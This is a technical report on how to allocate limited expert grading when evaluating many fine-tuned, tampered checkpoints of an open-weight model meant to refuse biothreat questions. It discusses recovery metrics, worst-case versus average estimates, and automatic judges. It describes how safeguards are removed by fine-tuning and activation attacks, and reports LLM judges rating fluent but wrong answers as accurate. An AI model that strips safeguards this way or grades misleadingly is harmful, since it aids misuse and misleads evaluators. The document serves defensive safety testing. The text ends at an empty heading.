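# Allocating expert grading across many tampered versions of an open-weight model

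## Why expert grades run short in tampering tests

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and alter it. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor users' requests and block some of them, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do this or recall downloaded copies. Any protection against misuse therefore has to be built into the weights.

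Such a protection is called a safeguard. Most often, the developer trains the model to refuse requests for hazardous information, such as information about biological weapons. Unlearning goes further by training the model again, after the main training, to suppress what it knows about a hazardous subject. A developer can also filter texts on the subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

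Tampering means changing a released model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate values it computes as it processes text) to undo a safeguard. The usual method is fine-tuning, or further training on texts the attacker chooses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of data filtering, notes that attackers could consistently undo earlier tamper-resistance techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps (each step is one update of the weights). Testing only the released version can therefore be badly misleading. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss before release. The release version scored about 0% on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, the model scored above the approximate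 human expert baseline of 20%.

### Attacks, checkpoints and recovery

Testers cannot know which attack a stranger will choose, so they try many. An attack type is a family of tampering methods, such as full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, or LoRA, which trains small added weight matrices and takes less compute. A run is one execution of an attack type with one random seed and one set of hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. Each run yields one or more checkpoints, which are states of the model saved during or after the run, and testers question these checkpoints.

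The usable share of a checkpoint, written p, is the fraction of its answers that experts grade as correct and usable. Taken alone, a usable share of 0.25 is hard to interpret, since a model without any safeguard might reach 0.30 on the same questions, or 0.90. Recovery places the figure between two fixed points:

R = (p_tampered − p_safeguarded) / (p_reference − p_safeguarded)

Here p_safeguarded is the usable share for the model as released, and p_reference is the usable share for an unsafeguarded reference model, ideally one that differs only in lacking the safeguard. Suppose experts find usable shares of 0.05 for the safeguarded model, 0.45 for the reference model and 0.25 for a tampered checkpoint. Then R = (0.25 − 0.05) / (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, which means the attack has closed half the gap between the safeguarded and reference models.

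Recovery can exceed 1 when fine-tuning adds knowledge that the reference model lacks, and it can fall below 0 when the attack damages the model enough to make its answers worse than the safeguarded version's. A smaller gap also makes recovery more sensitive to errors in p_tampered. An error of one percentage point shifts recovery by 2.5 points when the gap is 0.40 and by 10 points when it is 0.10.

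### What automatic tests leave open

The tests in *Deep Ignorance* are a good example of how much can be measured without experts. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data as a reference. They then attacked the models in three ways. The first was adversarial fine-tuning on texts related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). They did four of these runs, two with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA. The second attack repeated the procedure with harmless encyclopedia text, to see whether ordinary adaptation would also undo a safeguard. The third altered the models' internal activations without changing their weights, and the team ran it three times. They reported the mean and standard deviation for these three runs and for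 the four adversarial fine-tuning runs.

Grading was automatic throughout. The team started from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. They found that always picking the longest of the four options scores 46%, against 25% for blind guessing. To limit such shortcuts they made two smaller tests:

- a multiple-choice set of 868 questions, from which they had dropped every item that three other models could answer from the options alone;
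- a cloze set of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together and the software checks which answer it finds most probable.

Even after this cleaning, the two tests sometimes disagreed about the same attack. Altering the filtered models' activations worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice set but failed on the cloze set. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack had taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If so, a tester using only the multiple-choice set would have wrongly recorded that the models had recovered the knowledge.

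Neither format requires the model to write anything. A person with harmful intent might want a procedure with the necessary detail and its steps in the right order, and a model that can recognise a correct fact among four options may be unable to write one. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warn that multiple-choice results may correlate poorly with open-ended ones. Even so, automatically graded closed-ended tests made up around 40% of the biological risk evaluations that Anthropic described in its model reports, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

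Refusal scores record whether a model complies with a harmful request, and some also rate how specific and convincing the answer sounds, but an answer can score well on all of these and still be wrong. Such answers are more likely after tampering than in an ordinary test, because an attack may stop a model from refusing without supplying the knowledge it lacks, or may damage the knowledge it had. After such an attack, a model trained on filtered data could answer every question fluently and get most of them wrong.

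A model can answer most questions and still give few useful answers. In a pilot reported in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) put 1,010 open-ended questions about bacterial threats to an open model, which refused only about 8%. Experts then rated the answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and hazard to the public. About 88% of the answers scored at least 6 for accuracy, but only 42% did for completeness, and 10% did on all three scales. Only 1% scored at least 8 on all three. A refusal score would have rated this model as almost wholly unprotected, but it would have measured the model's willingness to answer, with little indication of the answers' value. The team chose the thresholds of 6 and 8, and another panel might choose differently, but someone with the right training would still have to read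 the answers before any threshold could be set.

### Who can grade, and how long an answer takes

Few people can do this grading. For their pilot, Ackerman and colleagues engaged 15 evaluators, a mix of specialists with doctoral-level backgrounds in microbiology or related sciences, biosecurity specialists, and people who knew how terrorists and states run covert operations. Each evaluator received between 200 and 400 answers. Because the design called for several opinions on each answer, this came to between 3,000 and 6,000 verdicts on 942 answers from a single model, or three to six per answer.

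Secrecy further limits who can grade, because the questions, model answers and grading instructions may all contain information that testers do not want to spread. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) used 48 biology answers graded by three doctoral-level biologists, and withheld both the data and the grading guides as sensitive. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to keep such details out of public reports and show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute. Testers under rules like these cannot post the work on an open crowdsourcing site. They have to find graders with the right degree and clear each one individually to see the material.

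Researchers agree that the work is expensive, but they seldom publish a price. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, call evaluation by human specialists "often costly and time-intensive", and Dev and colleagues consider it often infeasible on grounds of cost. Ackerman and colleagues give no time per answer. The figures that do exist come from harmless subjects:

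- In *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional work, experts took over an hour on average for each comparison of two or more pieces of work. They agreed with one another 71% of the time.
- Dev and colleagues had administrative assistants grade 47 school essays in about five hours, or a little over six minutes per essay.
- For *Large Language Models for Education* (2025), a study of automated answers in a graduate chemistry course, the researchers offered graders 2.50 dollars per question. To qualify as an expert, a grader had only to have passed a graduate class in biological chemistry.

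(The sample report text in *STREAM* has graders spending eight minutes per question, but McCaslin and colleagues made that figure up to illustrate good reporting.)

Fifteen minutes per answer is thus an assumption, but a plausible one, since it is well above the time needed to grade a school essay and well below the time needed to compare professional work. A long laboratory procedure could easily take more, because the grading guide for a single question in the biology set that Dev and colleagues used could list as many as 22 items to check.

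### How the grid outgrows the graders

The number of attacks to test grows much faster than the number of graders. Each new attack type has its own hyperparameters to vary, and testers want to repeat the whole set for every model or safeguard they compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 models, with 40 trials for each pair of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in total. If experts graded only 20 answers from each trial, they would have 151,200 answers to grade, which would take 37,800 hours at 15 minutes each. A panel of 15, the size that Ackerman and colleagues assembled, would need 2,520 hours per person, more than a year of full-time grading. Even at the six minutes or so it takes to grade a school essay, the work would take about 16,000 hours. Hossain and colleagues used automatic scores instead, and it is hard to see what else they could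 have done at that scale.

Machine time is a much smaller obstacle than expert time. O'Brien and colleagues report that their adversarial fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Grading 100 answers from one of the resulting checkpoints, at 15 minutes each, would take an expert 25 hours. A laboratory can rent more processors the same day, but it may need months to find a second microbiologist with permission to read the answers. The automatic substitute is a judge, a language model that reads and scores each answer. Dev and colleagues report that their best judge takes less than a thousandth of the time and money that non-expert human graders require. But a judge makes its own errors, so its scores cannot simply replace expert grades.

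### The running example

One example will serve for all the calculations that follow. Its figures are invented and describe no real model.

A team tests a safeguarded open-weight model with six attack types and 40 runs of each, keeping one checkpoint per run, for a total of 240. Every checkpoint answers the same 100 free-form questions, and a judge scores each of the resulting 24,000 answers from 0 to 1. The experts can supply 600 grades. One grade is one expert's verdict on one answer, so an answer read by two experts uses two grades. As in the worked value above, the usable share is 0.05 for the safeguarded model and 0.45 for the reference model. The team knows both shares from earlier grading, which does not count toward the 600, but real testers will often lack such earlier results.

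| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Attack types | 6 |
| Runs per attack type | 40 |
| Checkpoints | 240 |
| Questions per checkpoint | 100 |
| Answers with a judge score | 24,000 |
| Expert grades available | 600 |
| Expert hours for all answers, at 15 minutes each | 6,000 |
| Expert hours for 600 grades | 150 |

The budget covers 2.5% of the answers. Spread evenly, it gives each checkpoint two or three grades, which is too few to judge any one checkpoint. With two grades, the usable share can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, which correspond to recoveries of −0.125, 1.125 and 2.375. A checkpoint whose true recovery is 0.5 would look either harmless or more dangerous than the reference model, depending on which two answers the experts graded. The team could instead have experts grade all 100 answers from each of six checkpoints, but that would use all 600 grades and leave the other 234 checkpoints with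 none.

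## Choosing between average recovery and the worst case

The team has to decide what it wants to estimate before it assigns any of its 600 grades, because how it should allocate them depends on that choice.

### Four possible targets

Let R_i be the recovery of checkpoint i, and let e_i be the effort an attacker would spend to produce that checkpoint, measured, for example, in processor-hours or dollars.

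Average recovery is the mean over a stated set of attacks with stated weights:

R_avg = Σ_a w_a × (mean of R_i over the runs of attack type a)

The weights w_a add up to 1, so with equal weights each of the six attack types in the running example counts for a sixth. Average recovery is mainly useful for comparing defences.

The worst case is the highest recovery among the checkpoints tested:

R_max = max_i R_i

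A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the worst-case figure most, because release lets anyone try any attack on the weights.

The other two targets require a danger threshold t, the recovery at which the team would consider a checkpoint dangerous. Experts will usually find it easier to set the threshold as a usable share and then convert it. If they decide that a usable share of 0.25 is too high, the threshold in the running example is a recovery of 0.5. The team can then count the checkpoints that reach it:

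N(t) = number of checkpoints with R_i ≥ t

This count helps in planning for less skilled attackers, who choose their settings mostly at random. If 12 of the 240 checkpoints reach the threshold, 5% of runs succeed. An attacker who tries ten random settings from the same range has a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation holds only if the testers also chose their settings at random. If they used a search program that steers towards harmful settings, the share of successful runs will overestimate such an attacker's chance of success.

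Less skilled attackers also tend to have small budgets, and for them the team can look for the least effort that reaches the threshold:

E(t) = min e_i over the checkpoints with R_i ≥ t

The four targets can disagree about the same safeguards. Suppose a team compares two safeguards, X and Y, with one checkpoint per attack type, and knows the true recoveries:

| Attack type | Processor-hours | Recovery, safeguard X | Recovery, safeguard Y |
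|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| B | 5 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| C | 8 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| D | 10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| E | 40 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| F | 60 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Safeguard X has the better (lower) average recovery, 0.35 against 0.45 for Safeguard Y, but its worst case is 0.80. Two attacks on X reach the threshold of 0.5, and the one that needs less compute takes eight processor-hours. No attack on Y reaches the threshold. Someone deciding which model to release would probably choose Y, even though X ranks better on average recovery.

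### Why the worst case matters for release

An attacker needs only one success and can share the resulting weights with people who could not have produced them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. If someone publishes the checkpoint from attack F, safeguard X's resistance to the five weaker attacks no longer offers much protection.

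The attacker also moves second, deciding how long to train after the developer has committed to a defence and released the model. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects six published defences. They applied each defence to four models and attacked every defended model at three training settings, making 72 runs. They measured harmfulness at 21 points along the way using StrongREJECT, an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how far a model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. In all 72 runs the model ended more harmful than at release, by 0.372 on average. On one of the four models, at the most aggressive setting, all six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several runs harmfulness rose only as general capability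 fell.

These results are a good argument for looking at the worst case, but they also show how much the measured worst case depends on the testers' persistence. Testers who had stopped early in the same runs would have recorded lower scores for many of the defences. Trying fewer settings also lowers the result. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), trying a fifth of the configurations of one attack reached, on average, only 60% of the full search's success rate. Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials for each of three variants of a single attack. One change to the set-up raised the best StrongREJECT score from about 0.63 to about 0.7, while another did not improve it.

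More searching can only raise the true maximum over the tested checkpoints and lower the least effort found, so a short search makes a safeguard look stronger on both measures. Grading errors make it look weaker by inflating the reported maximum, since the checkpoint with the highest estimate often ranks first partly because of those errors. The team will therefore need a confirmation sample. A worst case of 0.80 means little unless the report also states how many attack types and runs the team tried and how long the runs were.

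Least effort is even harder to compare between studies. Casper and colleagues mention tokens, training steps, compute and human effort as possible units, and a safeguard can look strong in one and weak in another. They point out that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. When O'Brien and colleagues compared their attacks with earlier ones, they had to use the longest run each study had tried, although some of those runs were much longer than the attack needed. Curves like those of Zloczower and colleagues are more useful because they show where harmfulness first crosses a chosen threshold.

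### What the average can and cannot settle

Average recovery is much more stable than the worst case. If a longer run raised attack F's recovery on safeguard X from 0.80 to 1.00, the worst case would rise by 0.20 and the average by 0.03. With 240 checkpoints, the same change in one checkpoint would move the average by less than 0.001. This stability helps when a team compares two defences, because one lucky or unusually long run should not decide the ranking.

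The average also gives some idea of how much searching an attacker would have to do. It is the recovery an attacker could expect from picking one of the tested runs at random, with probabilities equal to the weights used in the average. Two safeguards can have the same worst case even if almost any attack defeats one of them and only one run in 240 defeats the other. The second will delay people who don't know what to look for, until somebody publishes the successful checkpoint or explains how to make it.

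The weakness of the average is that it depends on which attacks the team includes and how it weights them. Suppose the team believes that C and F are each three times as likely as any other attack type. If it gives those two weights of 0.3 each and the rest 0.1 each, the average for safeguard X rises from 0.35 to 0.49. Safeguard Y stays at 0.45 and now ranks first, although no checkpoint has changed. Adding weak attacks lowers the average. Three more variants of attack A, each with a recovery of 0.10, would bring the equally weighted average for X down to 0.27 but leave its worst case at 0.80.

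There is no agreed way to choose the weights. Casper and colleagues write that researchers do not yet generally understand which attack configurations are necessary and which are redundant, so an equally weighted list may count nearly the same attack several times. TamperBench, the benchmark of Hossain and colleagues, includes six attacks that fine-tune on harmful material, four of which use LoRA. Its results for a defence called CRL show how much the choice of attacks can matter. After fine-tuning on harmless text, the defended model had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.26, against 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85. If a team gave the two groups equal weight, CRL would appear to lower the average from 0.60 to about 0.56, even though it made no measurable difference against the malicious attacks.

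Equal weights per attack type are a reasonable default for a published comparison, provided the report also gives the mean for each type so that readers can apply their own weights. A team that wants to estimate both the average and the worst case has to split its expert grades, spreading some across many checkpoints for the average and concentrating the rest on a few for the worst case.

### TamperBench, a wide sweep

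TamperBench gives an average and a worst case for the same 21 models, so it shows how the two behave in practice. The models have up to 8 billion parameters, and five of them are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to which other researchers had added a defence. Of the nine attacks, two fine-tune on harmless text to imitate accidental damage, six fine-tune on harmful material, and one alters internal activations. For every pair of a model and a fine-tuning attack, a search program ran 40 trials and used the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. The attack on activations cost seven to eight times as much per run, so the team used one fixed configuration for it. (The actual number of trials was therefore about 6,700, rather than the 7,560 that 40 trials for every pair would require.)

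From each set of 40 trials, Hossain and colleagues discarded those in which the model lost more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and kept the remaining trial with the highest StrongREJECT score. A model's worst case is the highest of these scores across all the attacks, and its average is their mean across the malicious attacks. Each score in that average is already a maximum over several trials, whereas R_avg, as defined above, averages over all the runs of an attack type. The TamperBench average therefore shows whether many types of attack work, but is little help in estimating how many runs of each type an attacker would need.

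The worst case exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. Among the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it ranged only from 0.86 to 0.90, so it barely distinguishes them. A developer relying on refusals to make release safe would reach the same discouraging conclusion about every model.

The average separates some models better. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has a base version that has not yet had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests:

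| StrongREJECT score after tampering | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Average over malicious attacks | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Worst case | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The gap between Qwen3-4B and its base version is 0.08 on average and 0.04 in the worst case, and Hossain and colleagues found similar patterns at three other model sizes. They suggest that the later training may have made the Qwen3 models somewhat more resistant, but they do not call these models clearly safer. With a second automatic scorer, the averages were 0.62 for Qwen3-4B and 0.75 for its base version, a gap of 0.13, so the size of the advantage depends partly on the scorer.

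All these figures measure compliance, not expert-verified knowledge, so a StrongREJECT score of 0.85 does not mean a recovery of 0.85. A low score can also come from a weak model. After malicious attacks, the base version of the smallest Qwen3 model averaged 0.76, against 0.84 for the base version with 8 billion parameters. The two refused at similar rates, but the smaller model wrote less specific and less convincing answers. The team read ten answers by hand for each of several models, before and after tampering, but only to sort them into categories such as replies, refusals and incoherent text.

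### The limit on capability loss

Hossain and colleagues imposed the 10% limit because a search for the highest compliance score may select a checkpoint that the attack has badly damaged. When they removed the limit, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B for maximum harmfulness cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, on a test where random guessing scores about 10%. That model complies with harmful requests but probably gives little useful help. Relaxing the limit from 10% to 20% also raised harmfulness scores, most noticeably for Qwen3-4B and the smallest Qwen3 model. The reported worst case therefore depends partly on the limit the team chooses.

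Chance alone can also decide whether a run near the 10% cutoff counts. For a model that starts at 59%, a 10% loss means falling to about 53%. The team tested each checkpoint on 560 questions, so a score near 59% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

The limit also compares each tampered model with the same model before tampering, so it doesn't count any capability that the defence itself destroyed. TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated attacks, lowered the worst case of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. But the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended one. A developer would give up much of the model's usefulness for a modest gain in safety.

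General capability is also an uncertain guide to specialised knowledge. In 28 pairs of model and attack where MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on four other tests of general ability also fell by at least that much in 79% to 89% of cases. But changes in scores on LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of biology research skills, did not correlate with changes in MMLU-Pro scores. Whether a checkpoint passes the limit therefore may not show whether it has kept the biological knowledge that concerns the testers.

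The limit is mostly unnecessary when a team has expert grades. A wrecked model gives wrong or incoherent answers, which experts will reject, so its usable share will already be low. A checkpoint that has become worse at general reasoning but still writes correct hazardous answers is dangerous, and excluding it would understate the worst case. The limit is most useful when a team has only automatic scores. A team with expert grades should report the worst case without the limit, and can add the figure with the limit for comparison with TamperBench.

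### The gpt-oss study, a few strong attacks

Wallace and colleagues concentrated on a few strong attacks instead of a grid. They assumed a skilled attacker who had good training infrastructure, could collect specialist data, and had at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They made one version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, that no longer refused, and others that they also trained to perform as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

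The biology results in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) combined several kinds of grading. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote long-form questions on biological threats and detailed rubrics for grading them. A language model graded the answers, a biosecurity expert checked whether they agreed with the model's grades, and OpenAI adjusted the rubric and the grader in response. A language model also graded 108 short-answer questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, and 19 scientists with doctorates supplied the human baseline. Another test used multiple-choice questions on practical know-how. Twelve experts with doctorates provided the baseline for a new set of troubleshooting questions based on 52 unpublished protocols.

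The version trained for biology scored above the human baseline on the long-form questions but below it on both sets of protocol questions. It scored one point better than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of biological risk, on the multiple-choice test and worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models compared, though often by a small margin. SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, ran four further tests, on which the biology-trained version did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528.

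OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models without substantially advancing them. According to OpenAI's page for the study, dated August 5, 2025, the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues wrote that they believe the net new harm from release is limited.

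The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with, so those models' worst cases are probably higher than the study's figures. That would make the contribution of gpt-oss smaller still. But Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

The study's attackers were much better equipped than a search program with 40 short trials, which is an advantage in estimating the worst case, but the study still gives only a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more varied training data, better tools or further pre-training might have produced a more capable model. The small number of checkpoints would also have made full expert grading feasible. In the running example, 600 grades would cover two expert opinions on all 100 answers from each of three checkpoints.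 However, the reported scores on the long-form questions come from a language model's grades. A handful of runs designed to succeed also cannot provide a meaningful average over attacks or show how often a less skilled attacker would fail.

The release decision also depended on a threshold that outsiders cannot inspect. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before release and made 17 recommendations, including that OpenAI give clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but did not share them. Outsiders can compare the scores with human baselines and other models, but they cannot check how close the worst case came to the level OpenAI would have considered too dangerous for release. METR's review also did not cover actors with more resources than the study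 assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights.

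## Screening all checkpoints with automatic scores

The team first scores every checkpoint automatically and uses the scores to choose which ones experts will grade. Experts may never grade a checkpoint that ranks low, so a bad screening rule can hide the worst case however carefully they work.

### The order of work

The team starts by setting aside checkpoints so badly damaged that they can hardly answer anything correctly. TamperBench's 10% limit on capability loss could exclude dangerous checkpoints, so a cutoff just above random guessing is safer. Someone should also read a few answers before discarding a checkpoint, since a low score may partly reflect a failure to follow the answer format. Hossain and colleagues found that the model defended by TAR wrote out an option without its letter in 22% of its MMLU-Pro responses, and the scoring software did not recognise these answers as correct.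 When a language model graded the responses instead, the score rose from 18% to 24%.

Next, the team merges near-duplicates from the same run. If it had saved 21 checkpoints per run, it would have 5,040 checkpoints and 504,000 answers, and a single strong run could fill the shortlist with almost identical models. Comparing the checkpoints' answers to ten or twenty questions is enough to group those that barely differ. From each group, the team can keep the latest checkpoint that passes the ability check and store the others in case the experts want to return to that run. The running example has one checkpoint per run, so there is nothing to merge, and we assume all 240 pass the ability check.

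The judge then scores every answer with the same rubric. In the sample wording that McCaslin and colleagues offer for reports, two experts with doctorates in microbiology write the rubric, and the research team refines it while reviewing test responses from the automatic grader. The rubric has to be final before the main scoring begins, or early and late scores will not be comparable.

Once it has the 24,000 scores, the team sorts the checkpoints into strata, first by attack type and then by mean judge score. Three score bands within each of the six attack types would give 18 strata. The attack types matter most for the shortlist, while the score bands mainly help estimate average recovery. Finally, the team draws up the shortlist. Checkpoints left off it, including any wrecks, stay in the tested set and count towards average recovery.

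### What each cheap signal measures

The refusal rate helps find attacks that failed, but it barely distinguishes successful attacks from one another. After malicious attacks in TamperBench, the average refusal score was 0.10 for both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its base version. A checkpoint that still refuses may also contain a great deal of knowledge, as Wallace and colleagues found with gpt-oss.

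A judge's score depends on the criteria it is given. StrongREJECT, for instance, rates how specific an answer is without checking whether it is true. After tampering, the 1-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama model averaged 4.71 out of 5 for specificity, and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 4.82. The larger model almost certainly has much more knowledge, but the ratings barely differ. A judge with an expert's rubric does better because it can check for particular facts and steps, but it can still miss an error that the rubric does not mention, such as a wrong quantity in an otherwise complete procedure.

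Fluent writing cannot raise multiple-choice accuracy, but tricks for the format can, and the format tests only recognition. The subject of the test also matters. In TamperBench, scores on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, fell less than scores on MMLU-Pro, which tests general ability. A sharp drop in general ability may therefore overstate the loss of hazardous knowledge, which is another reason for a lenient cutoff.

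### How far automatic harm scores agree after tampering

The team's choice of automatic score would matter little if different scores ranked tampered models in nearly the same order. Hossain and colleagues checked this on 48 model-attack pairs, combining six models with eight attacks. For each pair, they measured how much tampering changed each score, then compared StrongREJECT with three other harm scores using Spearman's rank correlation. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

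| Harm score compared with StrongREJECT | Rank correlation | Square of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| SafetyGap | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Policy-Eval | 0.54 | 0.29 |

Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is at most half. SafetyGap is the closest of the three to the team's concern, because it measures willingness to help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The correlations are high enough to separate failed tampering attacks from successful ones, but the rankings can still differ a lot on which successful one is the worst. The correlations also compare automatic scores only with one another, so they cannot reveal an error that all the scores share.

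Even two versions of the same score can differ noticeably. Hossain and colleagues ran StrongREJECT once with a general language model following a rubric, and once with a smaller model trained to imitate the rubric's scores. For the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.85 with the general model and 0.76 with the smaller one.

Changes in StrongREJECT also had a correlation of −0.39 with changes in MMLU-Pro. Hossain and colleagues describe harmfulness and capability as largely independent on this evidence, which is fair for a correlation of that size. But because the correlation is negative, the models whose harm scores rose most tended to lose more general ability, so a shortlist of the highest harm scores would over-represent damaged models.

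### How far judges agree with experts

For biology and chemistry answers, judges seem to rank whole models much better than they grade single answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark on planning experiments, two researchers with chemistry expertise annotated 60 reasoning traces, the written steps of a model's argument. The part of the benchmark on predictive reasoning gave these rank correlations:

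| Comparison | Whole models | Single traces |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and first expert | 0.862 | 0.590 |
| Judge and second expert | 0.920 | 0.723 |
| The two experts | 0.940 | 0.651 |

On single traces, the judge agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Agreement is higher for whole models because averaging over many traces cancels errors in different directions. Screening should benefit in the same way, since each checkpoint's score is a mean over 100 answers. However, the team has to rank 240 versions of one model, which may differ much less than separate models do, so 0.9 is probably too optimistic.

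*LabCompiler* (2026), which describes a system that repairs flawed laboratory protocols and turns them into code, reports close agreement between the average scores given by experts and by an automatic judge. Experts re-scored 30% of the responses from every combination of model and task category, and their average differed from the judge's by between −1.6 and +1.8 percentage points, depending on the task. This is reassuring about averages but is little evidence that the judge ranks checkpoints correctly. A judge that overrated half the checkpoints by 0.2 and underrated the other half by 0.2 would match the experts' average and still produce a very poor shortlist.

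The evidence most relevant to hazardous answers comes from *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities. Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 harmful responses without knowing which model had written them or how the automatic judge had scored them. The judge came closest to the experts on the most harmful responses. Its scores fell relative to theirs as the harm increased, which implies that it scored the milder responses too high. In screening, that kind of error brings the scores of weak checkpoints closer to those of strong ones. One expert was also consistently stricter than the other two and never used the top of the scale. *FUSE* uses the judge only to rank the models and does not claim that it reproduces the experts' scores.

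### Fluent answers that are wrong

Studies in which experts and a judge grade the same answers from tampered models are hard to find, but the indirect evidence is worrying. Hossain and colleagues sorted answers by hand and found that 12 of 79 were incoherent before LoRA tampering, but only one of 79 was afterwards. A judge looking for obvious signs of damage would have found almost none in the later answers, although coherence is not evidence that the content is correct.

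LLM judges can accept false statements even on everyday subjects. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) includes an example in which a judge scores an answer about giving ChatGPT information in a chat. The answer calls this "training" the model and recommends a "Teacher" mode in GPT-J, an older open model. Information typed into a chat does not change a model's weights, and GPT-J does not appear to have such a mode, yet the judge praises the answer as accurate and up to date. One example cannot show how often this happens, but errors in a specialised laboratory procedure would presumably be harder to catch.

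### Which shortlist rules lose a dangerous checkpoint

Suppose that two of the 240 checkpoints have these scores:

| | Mean judge score | Usable share | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.375 |
| Checkpoint B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.25 |

Checkpoint A writes long, confident answers that are mostly wrong, while checkpoint B writes short answers full of caveats, more than half of which would work. B is far more dangerous, since its recovery is higher than the unsafeguarded reference model's, but the automatic judge gives A a much higher score.

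Suppose also that the shortlist has 24 places and 60 checkpoints have higher judge scores than B. Whether B gets a place then depends on the rule and on how B compares with other runs of the same attack type.

| Rule for the 24 places | B ranks 3rd of 40 in its attack type | B ranks 15th of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 24 overall | Lost | Lost |
| Top 4 in each attack type | Kept | Lost |
| Top 12 overall, plus 12 at random from the rest | 5% chance | 5% chance |
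| Top 3 in each attack type, plus 1 at random from the rest of each type | Kept | 3% chance |

Selecting the highest-scoring checkpoints across all attack types works only if the judge inflates scores equally for every type. That is unlikely, because the fine-tuning texts affect how long, confident or cautious a checkpoint's answers are. The differences between attack types can also be very small. Across the 21 models in TamperBench, the mean StrongREJECT scores for the six types of malicious fine-tuning ranged only from 0.76 to 0.84. This difference of 0.08 is slightly smaller than the 0.09 gap between the scores from the two versions of StrongREJECT on a single model.

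Ranking within each attack type removes much of this problem, since it compares B with checkpoints that write in a similar style. The drawback is that every type gets four places, even one whose runs all failed. The rule also fails if B's style is unusual for its type.

Random picks are unlikely to find one particular checkpoint, but they are much better at exposing a common fault in the judge. If 20 checkpoints resembled B and none had reached the top 12, a random draw of 12 from the remaining 228 would include at least one of them about 68% of the time. Random picks also test the judge's ranking. If the experts find as many usable answers among them as among the top scorers, the ranking is of little use.

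The fourth rule is probably the best default. A team with good multiple-choice tests could also reserve a few places for the checkpoints with the highest accuracy on hazardous knowledge, whatever their judge scores. B would have a good chance of being selected this way, but A probably would not.

### Why the highest scores collect the judge's errors

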